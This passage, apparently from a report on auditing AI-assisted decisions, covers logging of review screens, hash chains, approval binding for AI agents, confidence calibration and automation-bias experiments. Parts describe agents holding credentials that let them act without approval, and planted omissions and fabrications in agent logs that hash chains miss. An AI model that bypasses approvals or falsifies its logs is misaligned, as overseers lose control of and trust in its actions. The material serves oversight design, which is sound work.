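The record should next list what the reviewer opened, closed, searched for, edited and clicked, with times from a single clock. These entries show that a document was open, but not that the reviewer read it. The record should also include reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and show who wrote them. Reasons that the software drafted and the reviewer left unchanged are further output from the system. The last field is the exact action the system carried out. Later events, such as a successful appeal, belong in new entries linked to the old one, which is how Solozobov avoids altering a finished record.

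Every field also needs a "not captured" value. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), a study of approval prompts for AI agents, includes among its design principles that missing evidence should appear as missing. Zhao explains why with an invented e-mail whose authorisation log disappeared in a storage migration. The e-mail may have been authorised even though no surviving record shows it. Similarly, if a document viewer's log fails for an hour, an empty field would suggest that the reviewers opened nothing during that hour.

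### Three ways to keep the display record

An organisation can take a screenshot, store the data and page template so that it can redraw the page later, or log events in the interface.

A screenshot is the most direct evidence of what was on screen at one moment, and it reveals faults such as a missing attachment or a warning cut off at the edge. It doesn't show what was behind a link or what the reviewer saw ten seconds earlier.

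Redrawing the page from a template takes less space and lets an investigator open the panels the reviewer left closed. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues propose this method in *Guarded Commits* (2026) for approvals of AI agents' work. Their review screen is allowed to show only material the system has stored, and the record includes the version of the software that drew the screen. In a test on public data, they recovered the stored material intact in all 252,386 cases that had any. They did not test whether the redrawn page would look the same as it did to the reviewer, which also depends on the browser, the window size and whether the old software still runs.

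An event stream shows the order in which things happened. UIlog, a format that Solozobov reviews, stores each action with the element it touched, that element's place in the interface, the value entered, the time and the user. Repeating much of this with every event makes the format bulky. An investigator also needs the page's template to see where the events took place.

The sizes below are illustrative. They assume a 300-kilobyte image, 20 kilobytes of stored data, and 200 events of 300 bytes each.

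| Method | Storage for a million decisions | What it preserves best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot at the final click | 300 GB | The page as drawn, including faults | Earlier views, closed panels |
| Template plus data | 20 GB, plus copies of the old software | Full content, including closed panels | Loading faults, window size |
| Event stream | 60 GB | Sequence and timing | The look of the page |

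Most organisations would probably do best to store the template, the data and a short list of events for every decision, and to take screenshots of a random sample. Comparing the screenshots with pages redrawn from the stored template and data would show whether the redrawn pages can be trusted.

### A complete record of one loan refusal

In this invented case, a bank's model recommends refusing a loan and a credit officer confirms the refusal.

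| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | L-20417: personal loan of €14,000 over 48 months, 12 May 2026 |
| Input snapshot | Application form; credit report of 11 May; six months of bank statements; payslips for February and March. The model processed everything except the payslips, which were unreadable scans |
| Versions | Credit model 5.2; lending rules of 1 April 2026, with a cut-off score of 560; screen template 8.3 |
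| Output | "Refuse"; score 520; main reason "no salary received in February and March"; confidence score 0.71 |
| First screen | Application form and credit report, without the recommendation |
| Second screen, visible | Red "Refuse" banner, score and main reason at the top; income and debts below |
| Second screen, behind a click | Bank statements; a panel labelled "Documents (2)", which held the payslips; the draft refusal letter |
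| Left off both screens | The confidence score; the fact that the model had not processed the payslips |
| Defaults | "Confirm refusal" already selected; "Change decision" inside a menu |
| Reviewer | R-112, credit officer, trained on the model in January 2026; may approve or refuse loans up to €25,000 alone; 41st of 64 cases assigned that day |
| Judgement before the AI | "Approve", entered at 10:42:51 |
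| Actions | 10:42:07 opened the case; 10:42:52 recommendation appeared; 10:43:05 to 10:43:19 bank statements open; 10:43:31 clicked "Confirm refusal". Payslips and draft letter not opened |
| Reasons | "Income not stable", chosen from a list |
| Effect | 10:43:33 refusal letter sent, identical to the draft attached to the approval; application closed |
| Not captured | Scrolling; telephone calls; notes on paper |
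| Protection | Fingerprint of the previous record; signature of the bank's logging service; latest fingerprint lodged with an outside timestamping firm at 11:00 |

The stored payslips show that the applicant's employer paid her in both months, into an account at another bank. With the payslips on file, an ordinary log would suggest that the officer had all the documents and turned her down.

### What hash chains and signatures prove

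A record is worth little if the bank can quietly improve it after a complaint. The usual protection is a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters a single character. In a hash chain, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new record and the previous fingerprint:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's fingerprint, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining the fingerprint and the new record together. If someone later edited the loan record to show that the officer had opened the payslips, its fingerprint would no longer match, and anyone who checked the chain would see the break.

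An insider could tamper with the chain without being detected. Someone can remove the most recent entries, because a shortened chain still passes the check. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system for screening genetic designs, therefore lets the checker compare the log with the latest fingerprint and entry count, both stored elsewhere. Someone who controls the storage can also change a record and recalculate every fingerprint after it, a limit that *AuditWeave* (2026), a design for auditors' evidence, acknowledges.

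The answer to both is to lodge the latest fingerprint regularly with an outsider, or in storage that nobody can overwrite. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, aims to use qualified timestamps, which carry a presumption of integrity under EU law. The choice of outsider matters. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's cloud logging service can check the integrity of its logs, but the check relies on trust in Amazon, which fails if Amazon is a party to the dispute. A bank with sole control of its log of loan refusals has the same problem whenever an applicant sues it.

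A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these exact contents, but not that the contents are true or, as Kainan and Hershman note, that they include every relevant fact. If officers sign their own approvals, the signature ties each approval to an officer's account, which helps if the officer later denies giving it, but it isn't evidence that the officer understood the case.

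A hash chain also cannot reveal a record that nobody wrote. Zhao distinguishes integrity, which means nobody has altered the entries, from completeness, which means every event has an entry. Suppose a bank says that an officer reviewed every refusal, but its software can leave refusals out of the log. The signed log would look the same whether the software had left out an unreviewed refusal or there had been none to leave out. Zhao uses this to prove that no sound method can confirm such a claim from the audited party's records alone. Zhao also reports an experiment on the logs of AI agents in which a hash chain flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the agent's software flagged all 28.

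Zhao's remedy is to have a separate system, which the audited party doesn't control, record the same events. The bank's printing contractor could count the refusal letters it posted, and an auditor could compare that count with the decision records. It is easier to disprove a claim that every refusal was reviewed than to confirm it, because one posted refusal with no matching review disproves it, provided the review log is complete for that period.

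The display record is the hardest part to protect in this way. The bank's software both draws the page and records what it drew, and there is usually no independent record of the screen. A hash chain can show that the bank has not changed the loan record since 11:00 on 12 May, but not that the "Documents (2)" panel was on the page at 10:43. Sampled screenshots from a separately managed program would help with this.

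### Binding the approval to the action

In the loan record, the letter the bank sent matched the draft attached to the officer's approval. An ordinary system does not guarantee this match, but approval binding is meant to. In Zhao's invented example, a firm promises that a person approves every external e-mail. An agent then sends an attachment to a press address after someone confirms in a chat window. The log shows a click under a user's account. The firm's policy, however, required a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The server that issues permissions had none, so the e-mail broke the policy whatever the user meant by clicking.

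Bindschaedler and colleagues trace part of the problem to credentials. The person who approved a change to a program once also held the password needed to make it. Now the agent may hold the credential while the person approves on another screen, and the agent can act with or without the approval. Their design takes the credential away from the agent and gives it to a small separate program, which carries out the action only if the stored approval passes four checks:

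1. The route that the work actually took included the required kind of approval.
2. The approval was made under the policy version, and with the log of earlier approvals, that the system fixed at the start.
3. The thing about to be carried out has the same fingerprint as the thing approved. If the reviewer edited it, the record holds fingerprints of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result may go ahead.
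4. If the system reuses an earlier approval, the circumstances match, the earlier reviewer's authority still suffices, and the system has written a new record. An automated approval must pass the checks set for it in advance.

In the loan example, only the separate program would have permission to send letters. If other software rewrote the reasons for refusal after the officer clicked, the fingerprints would differ and the program would not send the letter.

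The evidence for the design is preliminary. Its check for required approvals classified all 999 test plans correctly, but the researchers wrote the plans and inserted the faults themselves. They also applied the design to 271,035 past records of code review, translation and writing assistance, but those records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials. The researchers did not compare the design with an approval system in use.

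A rule that let supposedly low-risk translations through without review removed a further 8.2% of reviews, and in roughly 63% of those cases the original human decision had been different. The log made the disagreements traceable to that rule. The design fails if the agent can reach the credential by another route, and the researchers note that coding tools commonly run commands with access to the user's own credentials.

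Binding links an action to a stored item but doesn't show whether anyone read it. The refusal letter matched its draft even though the officer never opened it. A person can also approve the exact action on the screen but miss its combined effect with earlier steps, so *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* recommends showing approvers their original restriction word for word, the actual recipient and tool instead of the agent's paraphrase, and the combined effect of the pending action and earlier steps. The system should check again if any detail changes after the review.

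### Storage, privacy and the surveillance of staff

Storage is the weakest objection to detailed records. Solozobov estimates that a minimal record takes 200 to 500 bytes and a full one 5 to 20 kilobytes, and that a simple hash chain on one processor could handle only 3 to 13 full records a second. These estimates are extrapolations from other systems. The low speed would matter for automated fraud checks on card payments, but it hardly matters when people make the decisions, because three records a second would keep up with 180 officers who each settled a case every minute.

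Solozobov suggests saving space by keeping full records only for high-stakes or anomalous decisions. That is risky if the model helps to decide which cases those are, because a confident mistake looks routine. The loan refusal, for example, raised no alarm at the time. An organisation that needs to save space would do better to set the level of detail by how much the decision could affect the person concerned.

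Privacy is a harder problem, because a full display record is a second copy of the applicant's salary, debts and bank statements, and the organisation may have to keep it for years. Solozobov recommends storing fingerprints of personal data instead of the data. A fingerprint can confirm that a document someone else has kept is the original, but it can't show an investigator what the officer saw. Anyone who has the fingerprint of a monthly income can also recover the figure by trying every plausible amount, unless the software mixed in a secret random value first. *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy tool for AI assistants that watch a shared screen, avoids the problem by logging its own decisions and no screen text. A record of human review made this way would lack the text the officer saw, which investigators need.

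A better compromise is to keep the personal data encrypted and separate for a fixed period. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a control system for AI agents, the software clears the encrypted contents when the period ends but keeps the entry and its fingerprint, so the chain still passes the check. The bank could then prove that it refused loan L-20417 on 12 May, but nobody could reconstruct the screen. The period therefore needs to be longer than applicants usually take to complain. Until it ends, the bank can limit who sees what. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes separate views for different roles. An auditor would see versions and overrides, while an affected person would see only the action that concerned them, its claimed basis, who was responsible and how to seek a remedy.

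The record is also a minute-by-minute account of an employee's work. A manager could use it to rank officers by speed, which would encourage the rubber-stamping that the record is meant to reveal. Officers who know the system logs every panel they open may open them all without reading them, which would make the log less informative. Some organisations avoid naming individuals at all, so an investigator can't tell from their logs who approved a decision. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company whose new logging system identified the client organisation using the AI but not the person overseeing it. Identifying that person would have required rebuilding the login system and might have conflicted with data privacy.

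Pseudonyms can help protect reviewers' privacy while keeping their decisions traceable. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), a proposal for recording public input into AI governance, warns that signatures can expose people to coercion and threaten their privacy, and allows them to sign under a pseudonym. A bank could identify a reviewing officer as "R-112" in the decision record and leave the list of names with its compliance office, which would open it only for a formal inquiry. The bank could also log which documents the officer opened, but not mouse movements or typing speed. It could agree with staff representatives that managers may not use the data to assess performance.

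## Recording the model's confidence

The loan record contained a confidence score of 0.71 that did not appear on the officer's screen. To judge whether the omission mattered, investigators would need to know what the score measured and how often outputs with that score were correct, and the record includes neither.

### Where a score comes from

A classifier is a model that picks from a fixed list of answers. It gives each answer a probability, and these add up to 1, so the probability of its pick measures how strongly the model favours that answer over the others. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, tested a classifier that answers "yes", "no" or "to be decided". Its calibration error was low, at 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test cases closely resembled the training data, and Chandrasekaran warns that anyone who uses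 the model in another field must check its scores again.

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. Software often combines them with a geometric mean, so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here m is the number of tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give a score of 0.71. The score measures how likely the model was to write those words after that prompt, not how likely the words are to be true. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers of five small open models fixed and changed only the text before each answer. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that originally produced the answer.

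Some software instead asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability it assigns to the token "True". In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026), this method cut one model's calibration error from 0.134 to between 0.064 and 0.080, depending on the prompt, but another model's error stayed above 0.3.

Another method is to ask the model the same question repeatedly and count how often it gives the same answer. This measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4o, by then an old model, sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into policy topics under eight different setups. All eight setups gave the same label to 908 questions, which would each have had an agreement score of 100%, but only 79% of those labels matched the human coders' labels. Some of the mismatches may be the coders' errors. Agreement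 between different companies' models can be even weaker evidence. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three models to predict whether coding agents would succeed. The three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

The easiest method is to ask the model for a number. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the number is only more generated text, because a model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right when they do". Some models are nevertheless fairly well calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested 15 commercial models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Calibration errors ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a human volunteer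 scored 0.053. Flash-Lite did worse than Google's older Gemini 2.5 models, so a newer model may state its confidence less reliably than the one it replaces.

Models are less well calibrated on harder questions. On Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of expert knowledge, models listed in August 2025 had calibration errors between 34 and 89 on a scale of 0 to 100. These figures overstate the problem for ordinary work, because the exam consists of questions that several leading models had answered incorrectly. But newer models still have the problem. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that in "a surprising number of cases" its model Opus 5 had confidently stated answers it was unsure of.

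A log entry that reads only "confidence: 0.92" is ambiguous because it doesn't show how the score was obtained. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated confidence is not, or the reverse. The entry should name the method and, for models that reason before answering, record when the software took the score. *CALIBER* (2026) explains that a score given before the reasoning estimates the model's chance of solving the problem, while a score given afterwards estimates the chance that this particular answer is right.

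### Measuring calibration

A score is perfectly calibrated if, among all outputs with score p, a share p turn out right. The usual measure of how far scores fall short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts past cases into bins by score, finds the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of right outputs, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases:

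ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

In this formula, n is the number of cases, nₖ is the number in bin k, aₖ is the share of those cases that were right, and cₖ is their average score.

Suppose the bank has specialists recheck 5,000 past recommendations against the full files, and they find that 780 of the 1,000 that scored between 0.90 and 0.95 were right. An officer who saw 0.92 on the screen would have expected about 80 errors in 1,000 such cases, but there were 220. The displayed figure overstated the model's accuracy by 14 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the margin of error with 1,000 cases is less than three points either way.

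If the average score in that bin was 0.92, the bin adds (1,000 / 5,000) × 0.14 = 0.028 to the ECE. If the scores in every other bin were exactly right, the bank could truthfully report an ECE of 0.028, lower than that of any model ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested. Yet its scores would be too high by an average of 0.14 in the cases where officers had most reason to relax. The bank should therefore keep the counts for each bin and the overall ECE. It should also record how it calculated the ECE, since Chandrasekaran uses two different calculations and gets 0.0338 and 0.0413 for the same model on the same validation data.

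A well-calibrated score can still be useless for identifying errors. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a system is perfectly calibrated if it gives every case the overall success rate, but identical scores can't distinguish right outputs from wrong ones. Analysts therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a right output scores higher than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

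The bank must also decide what counts as a correct recommendation. If it counts every recommendation that an officer approved, rubber-stamping will inflate the model's measured accuracy. Refused loans can't be checked against repayment, because the bank never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. Calibration data should come from real outcomes or from a recheck by people who have not seen the recommendation, and the log should record which the bank used.

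### Four values to keep apart

A decision record should store these separately:

- **the raw score**, exactly as the software produced it, with the method;
- **the calibrated probability**, with the version of the table or formula that converted the raw score;
- **the threshold and routing rule** in force at the time, including what the software did as a result;
- **what the reviewer saw**, whether a number, a colour, a word such as "high", or nothing.

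The bank could turn one raw score of 0.92 into three quite different messages:

| Raw score | Calibrated probability | Threshold and routing rule | What the officer saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | Not calculated | None; every case goes to an officer | "92% confident" |
| 0.92 | Not calculated | Raw scores of 0.90 or more go to the fast queue | A green badge reading "High" |
| 0.92 | 0.78 | Calibrated probabilities below 0.80 go to full review | An amber warning: "Check the documents" |

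If the log records only "0.92", an investigator cannot tell how the screen presented that score to the officer. Whatever effect such displays have on people in general, an officer who approved the case without opening a document has more to explain if the screen showed an amber warning than if it showed a green badge, since the officer can fairly reply that the bank's own green badge was reassuring.

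The loan record has no calibrated probability, and it doesn't show whether the bank had a rule for sending low-scoring cases to a senior officer.

### Thresholds and unpinned versions

Many organisations intend to send uncertain outputs to a person and let the rest through, but changing a prompt could remove nearly all of that review even if the written policy stayed the same. Yorke simulated such a policy by flagging every output that scored below 0.99. Under the default setup, this rule flagged 36.0% of outputs, and 83.6% of the rest matched the human coding, compared with 69.6% of all outputs. With a prompt to reason step by step first, the same rule flagged only 0.9%, and 68.7% of the rest matched, almost the same as the 68.5% for all outputs. Across the eight setups, the flagged share ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

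The likely reason is that the software used the highest probability among the valid topic codes at one selected token as the score. If the model wrote out its reasoning first, that token could come before the final answer, and the score might have little to do with the answer. Yorke therefore treats the scores as a description of the routing procedure, not as validated confidence in the final label. The simulation did not include reviewers, so it doesn't show how many errors they would have caught.

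The study also shows the problem with not specifying the model's exact version. Yorke called the model by an alias, a general name that a provider can redirect to a newer version, instead of naming a dated version. Yorke ran the eight setups in April 2026 and five repeats of the default setup in September. On average, two repeats disagreed on 2.78% of labels, while the other setups disagreed with the default on 5.0% to 11.6%. Some of that difference could reflect changes to the model between April and September, and Yorke cannot separate them from the effect of the setups. The original outputs cannot be re-examined either, because Yorke lost them with a deleted cloud environment.

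An organisation can avoid the first problem by pinning the model, which means requesting a dated version and recording it with every decision. If a provider offers only an alias, the organisation can store any version identifier returned with the output and regularly rerun a fixed set of test cases to detect changes. It also needs to record the full prompt, because Kim and Kang found that a calibration formula fitted with one prompt did not carry over to another. Each calibration table therefore applies to one combination of model version, prompt and scoring method, and the organisation should recheck it when any of these changes.

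Pinning doesn't make the outputs repeatable. Yorke set the model's randomness to zero, but its labels for 65 of the 1,200 questions still changed at least once across five runs with the same setup. A bank that didn't store a score in May therefore can't reliably recover it by rerunning the model in November.

### A record that stores probabilities and thresholds

Chandrasekaran's design shows that a usable record of routing can be short. For each case it stores an identifier for the input, the model version, the probability of each answer, the threshold, the version of the routing policy, and the final label. If no answer reaches its threshold, the software labels the case "to be decided", which can send it to a person. The model also learned to answer "to be decided" from training examples with too little evidence for a yes or no.

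In one test case, the only evidence was a statement that something might open up for someone. This supported neither yes nor no, but the model answered "yes" with a probability of 0.564. If the probabilities and thresholds are on file, an investigator can work out that a threshold of 0.60 for every answer would have sent the case to review.

Operators can change the thresholds at any time without retraining the model. Chandrasekaran suggests that a high-risk workflow could send more cases to review during audit periods. This flexibility is also a risk, since an organisation could tighten its rules while auditors are watching and loosen them afterwards. The policy version recorded with each decision would reveal this, provided nobody could alter that record.

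However, the record has no field for what a reviewer saw. It can show why a case reached a person, but not whether that person saw the probability, a coloured label or no indication of doubt.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent may take twenty steps before it asks someone to approve a payment, and each step may have its own confidence score. Lin and colleagues show that multiplying these scores can give the wrong chance of overall success, even when each score is correct, because the product doesn't account for how the steps' errors are connected. Suppose an agent has two steps that both succeed if the same coin lands heads. A score of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time. If one step needs heads and the other needs tails, the product is still 0.25, but the task never succeeds.

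Other ways of summarising the steps give very different results. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares the last score, the lowest and the average. For steps that score 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 and 0.98, these are 0.98, 0.60 and 0.87. An approver who sees only the last score could not tell that the second step was weak.

An agent can also estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed, but this forecast may be least reliable when someone has to approve the result. Lin and colleagues collected such forecasts at every step from four models and found that all four were overconfident late in the run. On simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps, Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts were about 12 points too low in the first ten steps and 42 points too high in the last ten. On shorter research questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts went from 25 points too high early on to 61 points too high near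 the end, though the later figure is based on only 13 forecasts. For the two models tested on the household tasks, the average stated confidence in the action that was their first error was about 0.85.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. Kaddour and colleagues had models inspect finished code and estimate whether it solved the task. Gemini 3 Pro predicted success 77% of the time on average, but only 22% of the attempts succeeded. In one case, a model gave a 45% chance of success before any work began and 82% after seeing a plausible piece of code, which then failed. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) suggests that this may be because agents get an immediate error when code is broken, but seldom get a warning when working code carries out a bad business decision.

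Since no single number covers the outcome, the log for an agent should include:

- the score for every step, with its method and time, and the token probabilities if they are available;
- each forecast for the whole task, stored separately from the step scores;
- the rule that combined several scores into one;
- the results of checks outside the agent, such as a test or a comparison with the supplier's invoice;
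- the score on the approver's screen, and whether it covered the pending action or the whole task.

Keeping the forecasts separate from the step scores matters because the two can be wrong in opposite directions. Late in the household tasks, the models were too doubtful about individual steps and too confident about the final result. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) collects token probabilities from the whole run because most existing methods assess confidence from the final action alone.

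### Whether to record an unreliable score

Some organisations may prefer not to store a score they don't trust. A figure of 0.92 looks precise, and a lawyer could later present it as proof that the officer had good reason to approve, even if it was close to noise. A score can even be worse than noise, as when Lin and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on the household tasks. Its forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, meaning they usually ranked failures above successes.

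But an organisation can discover such a fault only by comparing stored scores with outcomes, and may then be able to correct the scores. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues reduced an ECE of 0.42 to 0.01 by fitting a curve that converted the model's estimates into more realistic ones. However, the original estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58, and a curve that preserves their order cannot make them better at separating good code from bad. When Lin and colleagues corrected Llama's forecasts in a similar way, every case ended up with almost the same low probability. The corrected forecasts were well calibrated but did not help in choosing which cases to check.

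A confidence score that appeared on the reviewer's screen or decided which queue a case joined was part of the decision, even if the score was poor. Deleting it would remove evidence of what the reviewer may have relied on and mainly protect whoever chose to display it.

The objection is stronger for a score that nobody displayed, used or tested, but a label such as "stated by the model, uncalibrated, not shown" guards against misuse better than deletion does. If the bank had deleted the 0.71, an investigator could not ask why the officer saw a bold red "Refuse" with no sign of uncertainty.

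## Experiments on how screens change a reviewer's judgement

The loan officer saw a red "Refuse" banner and no confidence score, and had to click to see the payslips. Controlled experiments can estimate how much such features affect reviewers' judgement by showing similar people the same cases on different screens. These experiments measure average effects, so they can't establish why an officer made a particular decision.

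### How strongly a recommendation influences people

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, asked 223 physicians and nurses to judge from photographs whether a wound showed maceration, skin damage caused by moisture. They first worked without AI, then each made six decisions (1,338 in total) with AI recommendations that were sometimes wrong. A correct recommendation multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 10, and accuracy fell when the recommendation was wrong. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, describe this as a tenfold rise in probability, which overstates the effect because multiplying the odds by 10 turns a 50% chance of being right into about 91%.

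Skill and experience mattered much less. The odds ratio was 2.44 for people who had done well without AI and 1.89 for those with longer work experience. Trust in AI had no significant effect. In an earlier paper on the same kind of task, *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, Kücking notes that the participants knew they would see recommendations but did not know that some could be wrong, so reviewers who have been warned might do better.

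*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a similar effect in a 2023 study of radiologists. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and erred in 30% of the later cases, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

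Both studies varied whether the advice was right, without changing the screen. The experiments below varied what people saw or when they saw it.

### Confidence scores and warnings

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 175 university students played clinicians diagnosing an invented disease from tissue images. One group was told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, another that it was correct 80% of the time, and a third was told nothing about its accuracy. The first two messages contain the same information, but according to the paper, the warning about errors reduced the bias that the students picked up from the AI. The participants were about 18 years old on average and had no medical duties, so the result may not apply to professionals.

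A screen can also show a score for each case instead of a general warning. In an experiment on predicting people's incomes, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that case-by-case confidence scores helped participants judge when to trust a model, but did not by themselves make the joint decisions more accurate. In Axios' *In AI we trust — too much* (2019), however, a researcher named Lungren said that physicians at Stanford made fewer mistakes when they saw an accuracy estimate beside the recommendation.

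These studies only weakly support the claim that the loan officer would have decided differently if the screen had shown the 0.71. The bank had also never checked the score's calibration, and none of the studies shows that an unreliable score helps. A plain warning that the model could not read two documents would probably have been more useful to the officer. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) similarly proposes flagging unusual input separately and showing the flag before any explanation, because readers could overlook a doubt stated inside a fluent text. The paper did not test this design idea.

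### Explanations

Many people expect a reviewer who can read the AI's reasons to catch more of its errors. The experiments disagree about this.

In *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures. Their 228 participants, 72 of them experts, screened 48 real applications to a health challenge and made 3,002 pass-or-fail decisions. Each person worked under two of three conditions: no recommendation, a recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or the same recommendation with a written rationale. An on-screen timer counted down two and a half minutes for each application.

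Without seeing the AI's recommendation, screeners agreed with it 54% of the time. Agreement rose to 73% when they saw the recommendation alone and 75% when they also saw its rationale. The rationale had a clear extra effect only when GPT-4 recommended rejection on subjective criteria, which call for opinion. For those applications, the recommendation alone raised the rejection rate by 20.3 percentage points, and the recommendation with a rationale raised it by 31.8. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on objective criteria, the increases were 22.9 and 19.6 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts followed the AI's rejections about as much as other screeners did.

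Extra agreement does harm only if the AI is wrong. In all accounts of the experiment, rationales added nothing to decision quality beyond the bare recommendation, but the accounts differ on whether screeners given rationales still did better than people without AI. A later version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that screeners in both AI conditions did better than people working alone, and that rationales increased compliance without improving quality. Wright (2026), in the trade-press article *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a 2026 revision in which bare recommendations improved decisions but explained ones did not. In that account, rationales led screeners to reject more applications that an independent expert panel would have advanced.

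Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to other workplaces. The short timer left little time to check a rationale against the application. Everyone, including the group with no recommendation, could also open an AI-written summary of the application, so the comparison group was not entirely free of AI influence.

Other experiments also found that explanations persuade more than they inform. *Quality Without Usefulness* reports that AI-written explanations shifted users' confidence regardless of content, with no detectable gain in accuracy. An experiment summarised by Science to Startup compared explanations of varying persuasiveness. The explanations increased people's reliance on the AI whether it was right or wrong, and did not meaningfully change accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone.

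An explanation can also change which recommendations people reject without making their decisions better. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes a study by De-Arteaga, Schoeffer and Kühl in which people read biographies and judged whether each belonged to a teacher or a professor. The AI's explanations highlighted the words behind its predictions. People were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a prediction when those words concerned gender, but their decisions were no more accurate or fair. A reviewer's override is therefore weak evidence that the explanation helped them find an error.

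The main result in favour of explanations comes from radiology. LMU Klinikum (2026) reports that radiologists who received step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than a group without AI. Radiologists who received only a diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses were less accurate than those who received explanations, and those with the list were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Step-by-step explanations made radiologists more likely to recognise the AI's errors. The 12.2 points include the benefit of receiving a diagnosis at all, so the explanation's own contribution must be smaller.

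A mark on the image may help for a similar reason. In a 2023 experiment, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians were most accurate when AI advice came with a visual annotation, and the benefit was considerable for non-specialists in the task. The experiment, which is separate from Kücking's, had 223 physicians, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*. All the advice was correct, so the experiment can't show whether annotations help people catch errors.

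The findings may conflict because some explanations are easier to check than others. A radiologist can compare each step with the image, but a screener with two and a half minutes can do little to check a statement that an idea lacks promise. This would fit the finding that rationales increased agreement only on subjective criteria. But the studies also differ in the participants' training, the time they had and the quality of the AI, any of which could explain the results. Liu and colleagues conclude from earlier work that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

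*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in recruitment, proposes an experiment comparing people working alone, people shown only a prediction, people shown a rationale linked to the evidence, and a system that defers or asks for more information when necessary. The experiment would also test whether reviewers defer to the AI more for some groups of applicants than for others.

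An explanation has no effect on a reviewer who doesn't open it. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They often chose not to learn why the AI had flagged one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed the influence of race or gender. They skipped explanations most when their bonuses depended on repayment. The D^3 Institute at Harvard calls this "explanation avoidance". An investigator therefore has reason to ask how the reviewer was paid, as well as where the link to the explanation appeared on the screen.

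### Answering before the AI, and forced reflection

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), an experiment on how workers use AI advice, asked them for a provisional answer before showing the recommendation. If workers had seen the recommendation first, their agreement with it would not have shown whether they would have chosen the same answer anyway.

Reviewers who answer before seeing the AI's output can still be misled by it. In the radiography study *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted images and then saw the AI's feedback, which included a heatmap of the suspicious area and a yes-or-no decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was correct and fell by 4.8 points when it was incorrect (9.6 among students). Everyone answered first, so the study doesn't show whether people who saw the AI's answer first would have made more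 errors.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, studied the opposite order. Four radiologists reviewed mammograms from 220 women after seeing the marks of a first reader, either a commercial AI system or another radiologist. The researchers drew all marks as plain boxes so that their style would not reveal the source, and disclosed the source for half of the cases.

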